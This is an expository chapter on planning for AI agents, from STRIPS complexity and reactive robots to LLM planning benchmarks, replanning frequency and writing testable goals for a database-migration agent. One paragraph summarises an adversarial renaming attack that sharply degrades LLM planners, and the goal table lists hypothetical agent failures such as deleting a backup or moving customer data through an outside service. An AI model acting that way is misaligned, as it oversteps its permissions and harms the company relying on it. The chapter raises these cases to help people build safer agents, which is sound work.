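In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is *PSPACE-complete* for STRIPS planning in which states are plain sets of facts. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. "Complete" means that planning is, in the worst case, as hard as any problem in the class, so a fast method for every planning problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Almost all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.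 Bylander's result holds even if every action has only two preconditions and two effects.

In the Towers of Hanoi, a solver can run out of time even when it has enough memory. It needs to store only the current position of the disks, but the shortest solution doubles in length with each extra disk.

Bylander's result concerns the worst cases among all possible planning problems, so ordinary tasks may still be easy. *Blocksworld* is a standard test in which a planner rearranges towers of blocks, one block at a time. Naresh Gupta and Dana Nau showed in 1992 that finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method probably doesn't exist. Finding any plan that works is easy, though. The planner can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. An administrator who has migrated databases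 before has a similar recipe and hardly searches at all. Sub-goals also shrink the search. Bylander's result also applies to people and to every planning program, so it isn't an argument against language models in particular.

Planners often guide their search with a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One way to get an estimate is to ignore every action's delete list, so that a fact stays true once it has become true. In this relaxed world, the old server would keep running after the agent retired it. The heuristic $h_{add}$ gives each fact $f$ a cost in the present state $s$:

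$$h(f) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f \in s, \\ \min\limits_{a:\, f \in add(a)} \Big(1 + \sum\limits_{g \in pre(a)} h(g)\Big) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and adds up the costs of the facts in the goal. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, compared this estimate with the true length of the shortest plan on three kinds of problem. The average rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean that the estimate put all the problems in the right order of difficulty. They used only problems small enough for exhaustive search, with plans of at most 12 steps, so the figure may not carry over to long ones.

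### Feedback that comes late

An agent that learns by trial and error has to work out which of its actions deserve the credit or blame for a result. This is the *credit assignment* problem, and it gets harder the longer the result takes to arrive. When Zoë complains about her invoice, for instance, three weeks of actions lie between the faulty copy and the complaint.

In 2015, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from the score and the last four frames of the screen. They trained a separate copy for each game, using the same network design and settings. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the program averaged 401 points, compared with 32 for a professional human tester. In Montezuma's Revenge, where an explorer climbs through an underground temple, the program scored zero, compared with 4,367 for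 the tester.

The games provide the same kind of pixel input, so perception can't explain much of this gap. They differ mainly in how soon they give points. In Breakout, random paddle movements soon knock out a brick, which earns points. The first points in Montezuma's Revenge come from a key in the opening room, and to reach it the explorer has to go down ladders, swing across on a rope and jump over a rolling skull. A bad jump is fatal, and random button presses almost never reach the key.

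The learning rule explains why the program then learned nothing. The network estimated a value $Q(s,a)$, the total of future points to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, training moved the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the number of points just earned, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later points count slightly less. Points spread backwards in this way, from the action that earned them to the action before it, and so on. If the program never earns a point, $r$ is always zero and there is nothing to spread.

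Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues, then at Uber, solved the game in 2019 with a program called Go-Explore. They noticed that earlier programs would reach a promising place and then fail to get back to it. Go-Explore keeps an archive of places it has reached, and treats screens that look alike at very low resolution as the same place. It picks a place from the archive, favoring those it has rarely visited. It then restores the game to the saved state and tries random actions from there. Any new place goes into the archive with the actions that led to it, even if the program has scored no points.

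A simplified calculation shows why returning to a saved position helps so much. Suppose the way to a reward has five stages, and random play has a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each. A program that starts from the beginning every time needs about $100^5$, or 10 billion, attempts. If it can save its position after each stage and return there, it needs about $5 \times 100 = 500$.

Go-Explore averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge, and more than 650,000 when the researchers gave it some knowledge about the game. These scores come after a second phase of training, in which a network learned from the best recorded runs to cope with small random disturbances. The method relies on saved states, which a game emulator provides for free. An administrator can get something similar by rehearsing on copies of the servers, but nobody can restore a live database to yesterday's state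 without losing today's orders. (Later versions of Go-Explore could also learn to play their way back to a place.)

### Facts that the agent has to go and get

An agent can plan a single sequence of actions only if it knows enough at the start. Suppose it doesn't know whether the new disk has room, whether the two servers encode text in the same way, or whether a forgotten billing program also writes to the old database. A complete plan then needs a branch for every combination of answers, up to $2^3 = 8$ here and $2^k$ for $k$ yes-or-no questions. Finding out first and planning afterwards usually takes less work, if finding out does no harm.

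Language-model agents have often neglected to check the current state of their task. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four language models on 50 planning tasks written in plain English, using a formal model of each task to judge every action. In one condition, the language model wrote a complete plan. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could ask for the current state at any time, but an impossible action ended the run.

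The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when planning in advance, but only 40% when acting step by step. Acting step by step should be at least as easy, because the agent could read the task, write a complete plan and then execute it. The agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, and most of the failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not hold.

The test used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions, which are old models that don't reason at length before answering. The task descriptions contained everything the agents needed, so a perfect agent would never have had to look for information. The low rate of checking is therefore evidence that these agents acted on beliefs they had not verified. The test doesn't measure how well they would search for facts they hadn't been given.

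### Planning without perception

If perception were the main obstacle, agents should do well when given an accurate description of the scene. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Embodied Agent Interface* with 18 language models and two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. Instead of images, the models received the objects and their relations as symbols, such as a statement that a rag is on a window. The researchers tested each part of the job separately.

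In *goal interpretation*, the model turns an instruction such as "clean the fridge" into conditions that the final state must meet. The score here is F1, which falls when the model leaves out a correct condition or adds a wrong one. In *sub-goal decomposition*, the model lists intermediate conditions, and a search program tries to find actions that connect them. In *action sequencing*, the model writes the actions itself. For the last two, the score is the percentage of tasks in which the actions reach the goal.

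| Model | Goal interpretation (VirtualHome / BEHAVIOR) | Sub-goal decomposition | Action sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 / 81.6 | 89.4 / 60.0 | 65.2 / 81.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0 / 82.7 | 89.1 / 39.0 | 76.1 / 60.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 / 79.2 | 87.6 / 49.0 | 71.5 / 47.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26.9 / 70.9 | 78.4 / 21.0 | 59.0 / 34.0 |

The models' most common sequencing mistake was leaving out a step that a later action needed, such as opening a box before taking something from it. On BEHAVIOR, where tasks took 14.6 steps on average, 36% of GPT-4o's plans had a missing step and 9% had steps in the wrong order. o1-preview, the only model in the table trained to reason before answering, left out a step in only 6% of its plans, so this weakness was already shrinking in 2024.

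The models made different mistakes when interpreting goals. Asked to get the character a drink, GPT-4o included an open freezer among the conditions for the final state, although opening the freezer is only a step toward getting the drink. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table, while the correct answer had it on a plate. These mistakes seem to come more from missing what people leave unsaid than from poor planning. Sub-goals didn't make the work easier either, as three of the four models in the table did worse on BEHAVIOR at listing workable sub-goals than at listing actions.

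*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that agents that performed well on sub-tasks did not reliably complete the whole task.

Other tests suggest that perception and motor control are part of the difficulty. In *OSWorld* (2024), Tianbao Xie and colleagues had agents operate ordinary desktop software by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. People completed about 72% of the tasks and the best agent about 12%. More than three-quarters of the 550 failed runs they examined contained inaccurate mouse clicks. In many of these, the agent had written a sensible plan and then clicked in the wrong place. But a run can contain both a bad click and a bad plan, so more accurate clicking would not necessarily have prevented all of these failures.

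The two findings are compatible because the agents in the two tests perceive and act in different ways. An agent that runs a database migration from a command line gets its observations as text and never has to aim a mouse. If it fails, poor planning is more likely to be the cause than it would be for an agent using a graphical program or a robot with a slippery gripper.

### Whether language models can plan

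Formal planning problems require no perception, and a program can check every plan. *PlanBench*, a set of tests first published in 2022 by Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University, uses such problems. GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld problems, which had only three to five blocks.

The researchers then disguised the problems. In *Mystery Blocksworld*, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb", and the facts about the blocks are renamed in the same way. The rules don't change, so a classical planner, which doesn't use the meanings of names, can still solve the problems. GPT-4 solved fewer than 5% of them. Kambhampati concluded that language models cannot plan by themselves and mostly retrieve and adapt plans resembling those in their training data. He recommended pairing a model with an external program that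 checks its plans.

Reasoning models weakened this argument. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, it solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. But it solved only 24% of larger problems, which had 6 to 20 blocks.

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Augusto Corrêa and colleagues then compared models with the best planning programs on 360 new tasks. They based the tasks on those of the latest international planning competition, but wrote new ones so that no model could have seen the answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, a long-standing reference planner that looks for any workable plan rather than the shortest, solved 204. In a later revision, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the strongest planner in the comparison, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, while GPT-3.5 had solved none.

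When every name was disguised, the number of tasks solved fell to 152 for GPT-5 but only to 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A system that only retrieved familiar plans would have had a much larger drop. So the claim that language models can't plan by themselves no longer describes what the best models achieve on such tests.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) makes a stronger claim for one kind of problem, planning how to dig chosen blocks out of towers and stack them in a new one. Gemini 3 Pro produced shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 chosen blocks, whereas the planner LAMA ran into trouble at about 25. A second planner, which guarantees the shortest plan if it finishes, solved none of the problems within its 60-second limit.

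But these problems need little search. If the set of chosen blocks is $T$ and $depth(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of block $b$, the shortest plan takes

$$\sum_{b \in T} 2 \cdot depth(b) + 2(|T| - 1)$$

actions. Three chosen blocks with two, zero and three blocks on top of them take $2 \times 5 + 2 \times 2 = 14$. Anyone who knows the recipe (clear the blocks on top, then stack) can write the plan straight down, while LAMA has to manage without a recipe because it works on any problem. When the researchers put two chosen blocks in each tower, which complicates the recipe, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest plan fell from 21% to 10%. Even the 21% sits awkwardly with their statement that the model tracks the optimum perfectly. The experiment shows that a reasoning model can apply a good method to very large problems. It is weaker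 evidence that the model can find its way through a problem for which it has no method. The model also coped when the researchers rewrote the blocks as an abstract graph, though it began to fail at smaller sizes, so it was not relying only on familiar words.

Names still matter. Debnath and colleagues took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the names with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names and 40% with all of them replaced, although each problem's shortest plan stayed the same length.

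Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to rename the parts of a planning problem, rewarding it when the target model then failed. The resulting names cut the success of strong reasoning models by over 70%, even on fairly easy tasks. Obadinma and Zhu report that the models still showed some understanding of the renamed problem but reasoned about it badly. Ordinary tasks will rarely be so confusing, because these names were optimised to cause failure, but milder cases do occur. If the company's old server is still named "new-db" from the previous migration, an agent that plans by names could copy the records in the wrong direction.

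Language models have also been poor at recognising that no plan exists. The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested noticed in only 8.9% of their attempts at unsolvable tasks, and o1-preview had recognised 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld problems. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer a possible explanation. They gave 11 openly available models 1,040 questions about planning problems and fitted a statistical model in which a correct answer requires two separate abilities:

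$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1) \times \sigma(\theta_2 - b_2).$$

Here $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are a model's two abilities, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the question's difficulty on each, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. The two probabilities multiply, so strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other.

The first ability is judging single actions, such as whether one is possible now and what it would change. This improved with larger models and longer reasoning. The second is judging what the agent can ever reach, and which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. This barely improved, even when the researchers gave models files for recording visited states and dead ends. But the largest model tested had 27 billion parameters, so frontier models may well have got past this limit.

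The sceptical claim still holds when it comes to guarantees. Given a correct description of the problem, a sound classical planner returns only valid plans, and some planners can prove that no valid plan exists if they have enough time and memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro has no such guarantee. It failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and the user can't tell whether a plausible plan is valid without checking it.

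Formal tests also give the planner a complete and correct list of each action's preconditions and effects, which real tasks usually lack. When Li and colleagues asked models to write these lists, o1-preview's F1 score was 48% on VirtualHome and 70% on BEHAVIOR. The eight-step migration table is also incomplete, since it would let an agent test the backup after scrapping the old server. A planner could therefore return a plan that follows the table's rules but loses the company's data.

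## Choosing between reacting and planning

Planning takes computation, and a plan based on an incomplete description can go wrong. An agent can avoid both problems by reacting instead, as a reflex agent does. Robot builders argued over this choice in the 1980s. Designers of language-model agents now face the same choice, and they also have to decide how often a planning agent should replan.

Reacting is enough when the current input contains everything the agent needs and a sensible action now never interferes with a later one. An agent can restart a crashed application during the migration this way, but choosing which files to delete when a disk fills up needs planning, because a file that looks useless today may be the backup.

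### Shakey and the case for planning

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. It moved between rooms and pushed large blocks about. Someone typed in a goal, and STRIPS looked for actions that would reach it. One of these was push(k, m, n), in which the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. Nilsson and Fikes describe it like this, with their logical notation put into words:

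| Part of the description | Content |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot is at m, and k is at m |
| Deletions | The robot is at m; k is at m |
| Additions | The robot is at n; k is at n |

Suppose the robot is at a, a box is at b, and the goal is to have the box at c. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds. The proof fails because the fact "the box is at c" is missing, so STRIPS looks for an action that adds it and finds push(box, m, c). This action requires the robot and the box to be at m. The box is at b, so m must be b, and the only missing fact is "the robot is at b". The action goto(a, b) adds that fact and can run immediately. The plan is therefore goto(a, b) followed by push(box, b, c).

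This method, *means-ends analysis*, came from an earlier program called the General Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes used it in STRIPS instead of trying every possible action from the starting state, because they expected robots to have so many actions that such a search would be impractical.

The best argument for planning is that a few such descriptions serve many goals, including goals nobody had in mind when writing them. Trying out a bad plan also uses only computing time. If pushing the box would block the only door, and the descriptions cover blocked doors, the planner can detect this in its model before the robot acts, while a robot without a model would discover it only after getting stuck.

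Shakey's surroundings made planning easier because the researchers had prepared the rooms for it and little moved except the robot. Kaelbling (1987) argued in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems* that outside such carefully designed settings, a robot has to respond to changes as they happen.

### Robots and penguins without plans

Rodney Brooks at MIT wanted robots that could work in ordinary offices. He built them in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. In an early design, the lowest layer moved the robot away from nearby objects, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places to explore. All the layers ran at once, and a higher layer could override signals in a lower one. If the third layer broke down, the robot still wandered without hitting anything. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks reported that a series of such robots worked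 unsupervised in standard offices.

One of them, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. One behaviour drove the robot until its arm was in front of a can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move whenever the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between its fingers. Each action changed the world in a way that set off the next. If someone put a can in the robot's hand, which would have disrupted a fixed plan, the fingers still closed and the arm drew back as usual.

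Herbert needed no plan because it could sense its progress from its surroundings. Its job was also easy, because any can would do and missing one did no harm. Brooks objected to traditional representations and to explicit goals inside the machine, but not to all internal models. A later survey with almost the same title as his paper, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his clarification that a robot may contain partial models of the world.

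Philip Agre and David Chapman made a similar case with the video game Pengo. As Spector describes it in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Both the penguin and the bees can kick blocks to make them slide, and a sliding block can kill a bee. The program in *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) played the game without an explicit model of the world, though its play looked planned.

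Pengi's rules referred to things by their role, such as "the bee on the other side of the block next to me". Any bee could fill that role, so the program didn't need separate rules for each one. Agre and Chapman accepted that people make plans, but argued that improvising from moment to moment is more basic, because even someone with a plan has to keep deciding what to do now. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, disputed a stronger view they attributed to this school, that planning is irrelevant to everyday activity.

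### A stored reaction for every situation

In 1987, Marcel Schoppers proposed a way to combine a planner's foresight with the speed of a reflex agent. A *universal plan* stores an action for every possible situation. If something unexpected happens, the agent looks up the action for the new situation. In his example, a baby wanders around knocking over the blocks that a robot is trying to stack.

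Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, objected in 1989 that such plans would usually be far too large to store. Take an agent with $n$ yes-or-no sensors that only has to decide whether to act. It can meet $2^n$ situations, each of which needs a yes or a no, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible universal plans. Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that one can build from $g$ logic gates. A gate with two inputs can be any of 16 types, and each input can come from any of the $g$ gates or $n$ sensors. So can the final output. This gives at most

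$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+1}$$

circuits. To have enough circuits for all the plans, one needs about 20 million gates for 30 sensors, which a modern chip easily provides. For 60 sensors, one needs about 10 quadrillion, far more than any chip has.

The count covers all possible plans, and most of these are lists of yes and no without any pattern. Schoppers answered that real planning problems have structure, which a compact plan can exploit. Ginsberg's counterexample was a set of nine lettered blocks that the agent had to stack to spell "fruitcake". The letters alone can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways. Nils Nilsson had found a compact universal plan for this task, but only by adding sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg thought that such sensors already did much of the planning. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead,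 a program like Pengi that solved the fruitcake problem efficiently. He also denied that Pengi was a universal plan. Much of this dispute depends on how much of the work perception is allowed to do before the rules apply.

In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Jonsson and Backstrom later proved a limit that doesn't depend on typical plans being patternless. They called a universal plan small if its size grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and fast if the time it takes to find an action is limited in the same way. For some kinds of planning problem, no universal plan can be both small and fast and still reach the goal whenever it is reachable. The proof assumes, as most theorists believe, that the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of ever harder classes of problem, does not collapse into its lower levels. The result holds even if actions never delete anything and have at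 most two preconditions.

The problem is easy if the program doesn't have to be both small and fast. A huge decision tree can answer quickly. A small program can make a complete plan, carry out only the first action and then plan again, but it may be very slow.

Ginsberg did not object to storing responses to likely situations. He also discussed Nilsson's suggestion that one of the stored actions could be "plan". The agent would then react to familiar situations and call a planner for the rest.

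### Layers that do both

Many robot designers also combined planning with reacting. Agre mentions 1987 work by Firby and by Georgeff and Lansky as attempts to do this. By the 1990s, a common design had three layers. The bottom layer ran fast feedback loops, such as following a wall. The middle layer chose which loops to run, using stored procedures for jobs like going through a door, and kept track of what it had tried. The top layer planned, which could take minutes, while the lower layers kept the robot safe. NASA tested a system that joined a planner to a reactive program on its Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999.

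*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as test beds for complete agents, partly because experiments there are cheap. Many language-model agents now work in such environments, where slow reasoning often does little harm because a database, for example, usually stays the same while the model writes its reasoning out. In the video game Pengo, by contrast, the bees keep moving while an agent reasons.

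### Thinking at each step or planning first

In 2022, Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced *ReAct*, a method in which a language model mixes written thoughts with actions and reads the result of each action before continuing. A thought might be a plan, a note about what is left to do or a guess about where to find a lamp. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, the model solved 71% of tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt that had it write only actions.

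Binfeng Xu and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2023 with *ReWOO*, which has the model write the whole plan before it sees any results. The plan uses placeholders, such as "find the film's director, call the answer E1, then find where E1 was born". Ordinary software runs the searches, and the model reads all the results at the end. *ReWOO* reported slightly higher accuracy than ReAct with about a fifth of the tokens on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Much of the reduction came from not sending the growing transcript back to the model after every search.

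Writing the plan first works well when the agent can predict which steps it will need, as in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' planning tasks.

An agent working on websites can do better by revising its plan as it goes. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), Lutfi Eren Erdogan and colleagues trained one language model to write plans and another to carry them out in a browser. On 165 web tasks, the pair succeeded 44% of the time with a single plan made at the start, and 54% of the time when the planner revised the plan after every action. Revising lets the planner use what the agent finds on each page, which is hard to predict at the start.

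### How often to make a new plan

But planning at every step isn't always best. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often an agent planned in Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B without extra training and ran 100 games per setting.

| When the model writes a plan | Score (1 is the maximum) | Average tokens written |
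|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and it barely improved the score over never planning. Even the best planning frequency raised the score by only 0.036 and used about twenty times as many tokens as never planning.

In a second test, agents had to find a path through a partly hidden network. The agent that planned at every step most often returned to where it had been two steps earlier. Paglieri and colleagues conclude that frequent planning makes an agent keep changing its plan.

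An example from Jonsson and Backstrom shows that this can happen even if every plan is valid. In a version adapted to the migration, the copy works whether or not the company has paused new orders. The planner proposes to pause orders and then copy if they are running, and to resume them and then copy if they are paused. An agent that replans after every action will pause and resume orders forever, although it would have finished if it had followed either plan to the end. A planner that always finds a shortest plan avoids this problem, because each action brings the goal one step closer, but a language model isn't guaranteed to find a shortest plan.

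The best planning frequency also depended on the model and the task. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the hidden network with no plan or with one at the start, perhaps because the task was easy for it. In Crafter, constant planning hurt Gemini's performance, partly because the model confused the markers for plans with those for its own reasoning. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did sharply worse in Crafter the more it planned. All three models are now old, and none was using built-in reasoning, so planning every four steps shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

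When Yao and colleagues tested ReAct in ALFWorld, they let the model decide when to write a thought, and it did so only now and then. Paglieri and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they count ReAct as planning at every step, and the ALFWorld result is compatible with a benefit from occasional planning.

Telling a model to plan only when necessary didn't work reliably in the Crafter study, because models often either always planned or never did. So the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 games played by the larger model, with its plans included, and then used reinforcement learning. The small model scored 0.387 with only 1,714 tokens, compared with 0.298 for a version trained the same way but without the plans. The example games were essential, because with reinforcement learning alone, the agent that could plan scored 0.210, lower than the 0.274 scored by the agent that couldn't.

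In their analysis, a new plan is worth making when the expected improvement over the old plan exceeds the cost in tokens, delay and instability. An old plan also becomes less useful as the situation changes. A simple calculation shows how these factors trade off. Suppose making a plan costs as much as $c$ wasted steps. At each step there is a small probability $q$ that something makes the plan useless without the agent noticing. If the agent replans every $k$ steps, it wastes about

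$$\frac{c}{k} + \frac{qk}{2}$$

steps for each step it takes, which is lowest at $k = \sqrt{2c/q}$. With $c = 2$ and a surprise every 100 steps on average, the agent should replan every 20 steps. If surprises are four times rarer, it should replan every 40. An agent that can notice surprises doesn't need a timetable and can replan when one occurs.

### Robots with a slow model and a fast one

Delays are a bigger problem for robots, because a slipping cup can fall before a large model finishes reasoning. Several companies therefore use a slow model to choose sub-tasks and a fast one to control the robot's body.

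Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (September 2025) uses one model to reason and another to act. If asked to sort rubbish by the local rules, the reasoning model can look up the rules online and then give the action model one instruction at a time in ordinary language. The action model turns each instruction and the camera images into movements.

In February 2025, the robot company Figure announced *Helix*, which uses two networks to control a robot. The slow network has 7 billion parameters and interprets the scene and the request 7 to 9 times a second. The fast network has 80 million parameters and controls the upper body 200 times a second, so it issues roughly 25 commands for every update from the slow one. In January 2026, Helix 02 added a third network below these, which runs 1,000 times a second and handles balance and whole-body coordination.

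People can't read the list of numbers that Helix's slow network passes on, but they can inspect and correct a sub-task when the instructions are in words. Paglieri and colleagues found a similar benefit in Crafter. When a person wrote the plans, their trained agent took about 20 attempts to finish the game by collecting a diamond, which no agent had done alone.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (April 2025) uses one model to both plan and act. It first writes a sub-task such as "pick up the plate", then produces movements for the next second. The company tested it on cleaning jobs in homes that were not in the training data. The complete system did best, narrowly beating a version in which a person chose the sub-tasks. The second-best version had learned to write sub-tasks in training but didn't write any during the test. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come from learning about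 sub-tasks, and less from writing them out during the test. These are the company's own tests, and the narrow win is weak evidence that the model chooses sub-tasks better than a person does.

Similarly, when Paglieri and colleagues penalised the Crafter agents for every token in a plan, the agents planned less but scored about as well. The researchers suspect that the network had started doing some of the planning internally.

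### Planning that nobody programmed

An agent that looks like a reflex agent from the outside may be planning internally. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the game using only rewards, with no planning program and no model of the game. It still solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

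In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for plans inside such a network. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict for each square whether the agent would later step on it or push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes could read out whole routes before the agent moved, and the routes became more accurate with more computation. A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the activity to represent a different route, and the agent often took it. The network appears to form a plan, evaluate it and change it, in a way that resembles a search from both ends.

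Anthropic found a smaller example in a language model the same year. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse, words that could end the next line were active inside the model before it began that line, and changing those words changed the whole line. The lack of a written plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent isn't planning, though neither result shows that a language model plans a two-day migration internally.

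In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a more general result. If an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can work out from its choices how its surroundings respond to actions. Suppose a command succeeds 70% of the time, and the agent must choose between two goals, "at most $k$ of the next $n$ attempts succeed" and "more than $k$ succeed". A competent agent prefers the second when $k$ is small and the first when $k$ is large. It switches when $k$ is near 70% of $n$, so the observer can estimate the probability from the switching point.

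If the true probability is $P$, and the agent achieves at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible success rate on goals of up to $n$ stages, the error of such an estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a perfect agent with $P = 0.7$ and $n = 101$, the error bound is about 0.065. The estimate improves as the goals get longer. Richens and colleagues showed that no such method can work for agents that only pursue goals one step ahead.

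The proof assumes that the agent sees the full state and that the rules of its world stay the same. It shows only that the agent's behaviour contains the information. The agent might have absorbed it during training and never use anything like a model when it acts. Herbert and Pengi are consistent with the proof because each had a narrow job. But a designer who wants one agent to handle many unfamiliar long tasks can't expect to avoid world models by leaving out the planner, because the network will still contain a world model in a form that is harder to inspect.

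### What to decide on

An agent should choose between reacting and planning mainly by whether the action can be undone. In the migration, it can react freely while it looks up record counts, since a bad query wastes only a few seconds. Before it retires the old server, it should work out what would happen if the backup were unreadable.

How long a plan stays useful depends on how fast things change and how detailed the plan is. If customers place orders every second, a plan that lists each record to copy is out of date before the copying ends. The plan "copy everything, then copy whatever has changed since" still works, because it doesn't list particular records.

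An agent should plan only as far ahead as it can predict. If it is moving records to a new server and doesn't yet know how that server encodes text, copying a hundred records as a test will help more than planning the switch-over in detail.

Delay matters most when something is already going wrong. If the application starts rejecting orders after the switch, the company loses sales while the agent works out a response, and a hasty return to the old server could lose the orders received since the switch. The team should plan that response beforehand, including how to carry the new orders back, and store it as a reaction the agent can use immediately.

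## Stating a goal that can be tested

Before an agent can plan, someone has to tell it what counts as finished. People leave most of this unsaid when they assign work to each other. "Move the customer database to the new server" is enough for an administrator who has been with the company for years and knows that the shop can't close on a Saturday. An agent that takes the sentence literally could copy the records, leave the application running on the old server, and correctly report that it has moved the database.

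A usable goal for a long task includes a condition that must hold at the end, conditions the agent must never break along the way, a budget, and rules for when to stop or ask. For the migration, the company might write the following.

| Part | What the company writes | Failure that the line catches |
|---|---|---|
| End | Every customer record is on the new server exactly once, and every field matches | A half-finished copy, duplicate rows, garbled accents |
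| End | The application and the billing program read and write on the new server | A program that goes on writing to the old database |
| End | The old server is off, and a separate disk holds a backup that the team has restored successfully | A backup that turns out to be unreadable |
| Never | Before a named person approves, the agent deletes no backup and nothing on the old server | An agent that deletes the backup to free disk space |
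| Never | Orders stop for at most 30 minutes in total | A perfect copy that closes the shop for a day |
| Never | Customer data stays on the two servers and the backup disk | A transfer through an outside file-sharing service |
| Budget | Two days up to the switch-over, €200 of computing, three tries per failed command | An agent that reruns the same failing copy all weekend |
| Stop | The agent stops and reports if an unlisted program uses the old database, or if it can't satisfy every line | A switch-over that cuts off a forgotten program |
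| Ask | The agent gets approval before it switches the application over and before it retires the old server | An irreversible step based on a misread number |

The end condition and the "never" lines need different kinds of checking. Suppose a run passes through the states $s_0, \dots, s_n$ by means of the actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. If $G$ is the end condition, $C$ the conditions that must always hold and $B$ the budget, the run succeeds when

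$$G(s_n), \qquad C(s_t) \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n} cost(a_t) \le B.$$

A STRIPS goal covers only $G$. An administrator who looks at the servers afterwards can tell whether $G$ was met, but not $C$. If the agent sent the records through a file-sharing service and then deleted them there, both servers would look as they should. The company has to watch for such violations during the run or, better, give the agent an account that can't reach outside machines.

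The lines can also turn out to conflict. If the last changes take two hours to copy with orders paused, no agent can meet the 30-minute limit and still match every record. Without a rule for stopping, the agent has to choose which of the two to break.

### End states, procedures, rewards and tests

The company could also have given the agent a procedure, a reward to maximise or a set of tests, but each of these fails in a different way.

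A goal that describes an end state lets the agent choose the method, so the agent can adapt to surprises such as a full disk. But it also allows any method that isn't explicitly forbidden, so it needs "never" lines that state what the agent must not do.

A procedure, such as the list of eight steps, is easy to audit and suits work where the order matters. But it fails when something happens that its author didn't foresee, and an agent can follow every step without getting the result. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes another risk, that a wrong technical detail in a plan will cause errors in everything built on it. The engineer who wrote it had one agent expand a short request into a specification for another agent to build. Because of this risk, he told the planning agent to specify the deliverables and leave out the technical details.

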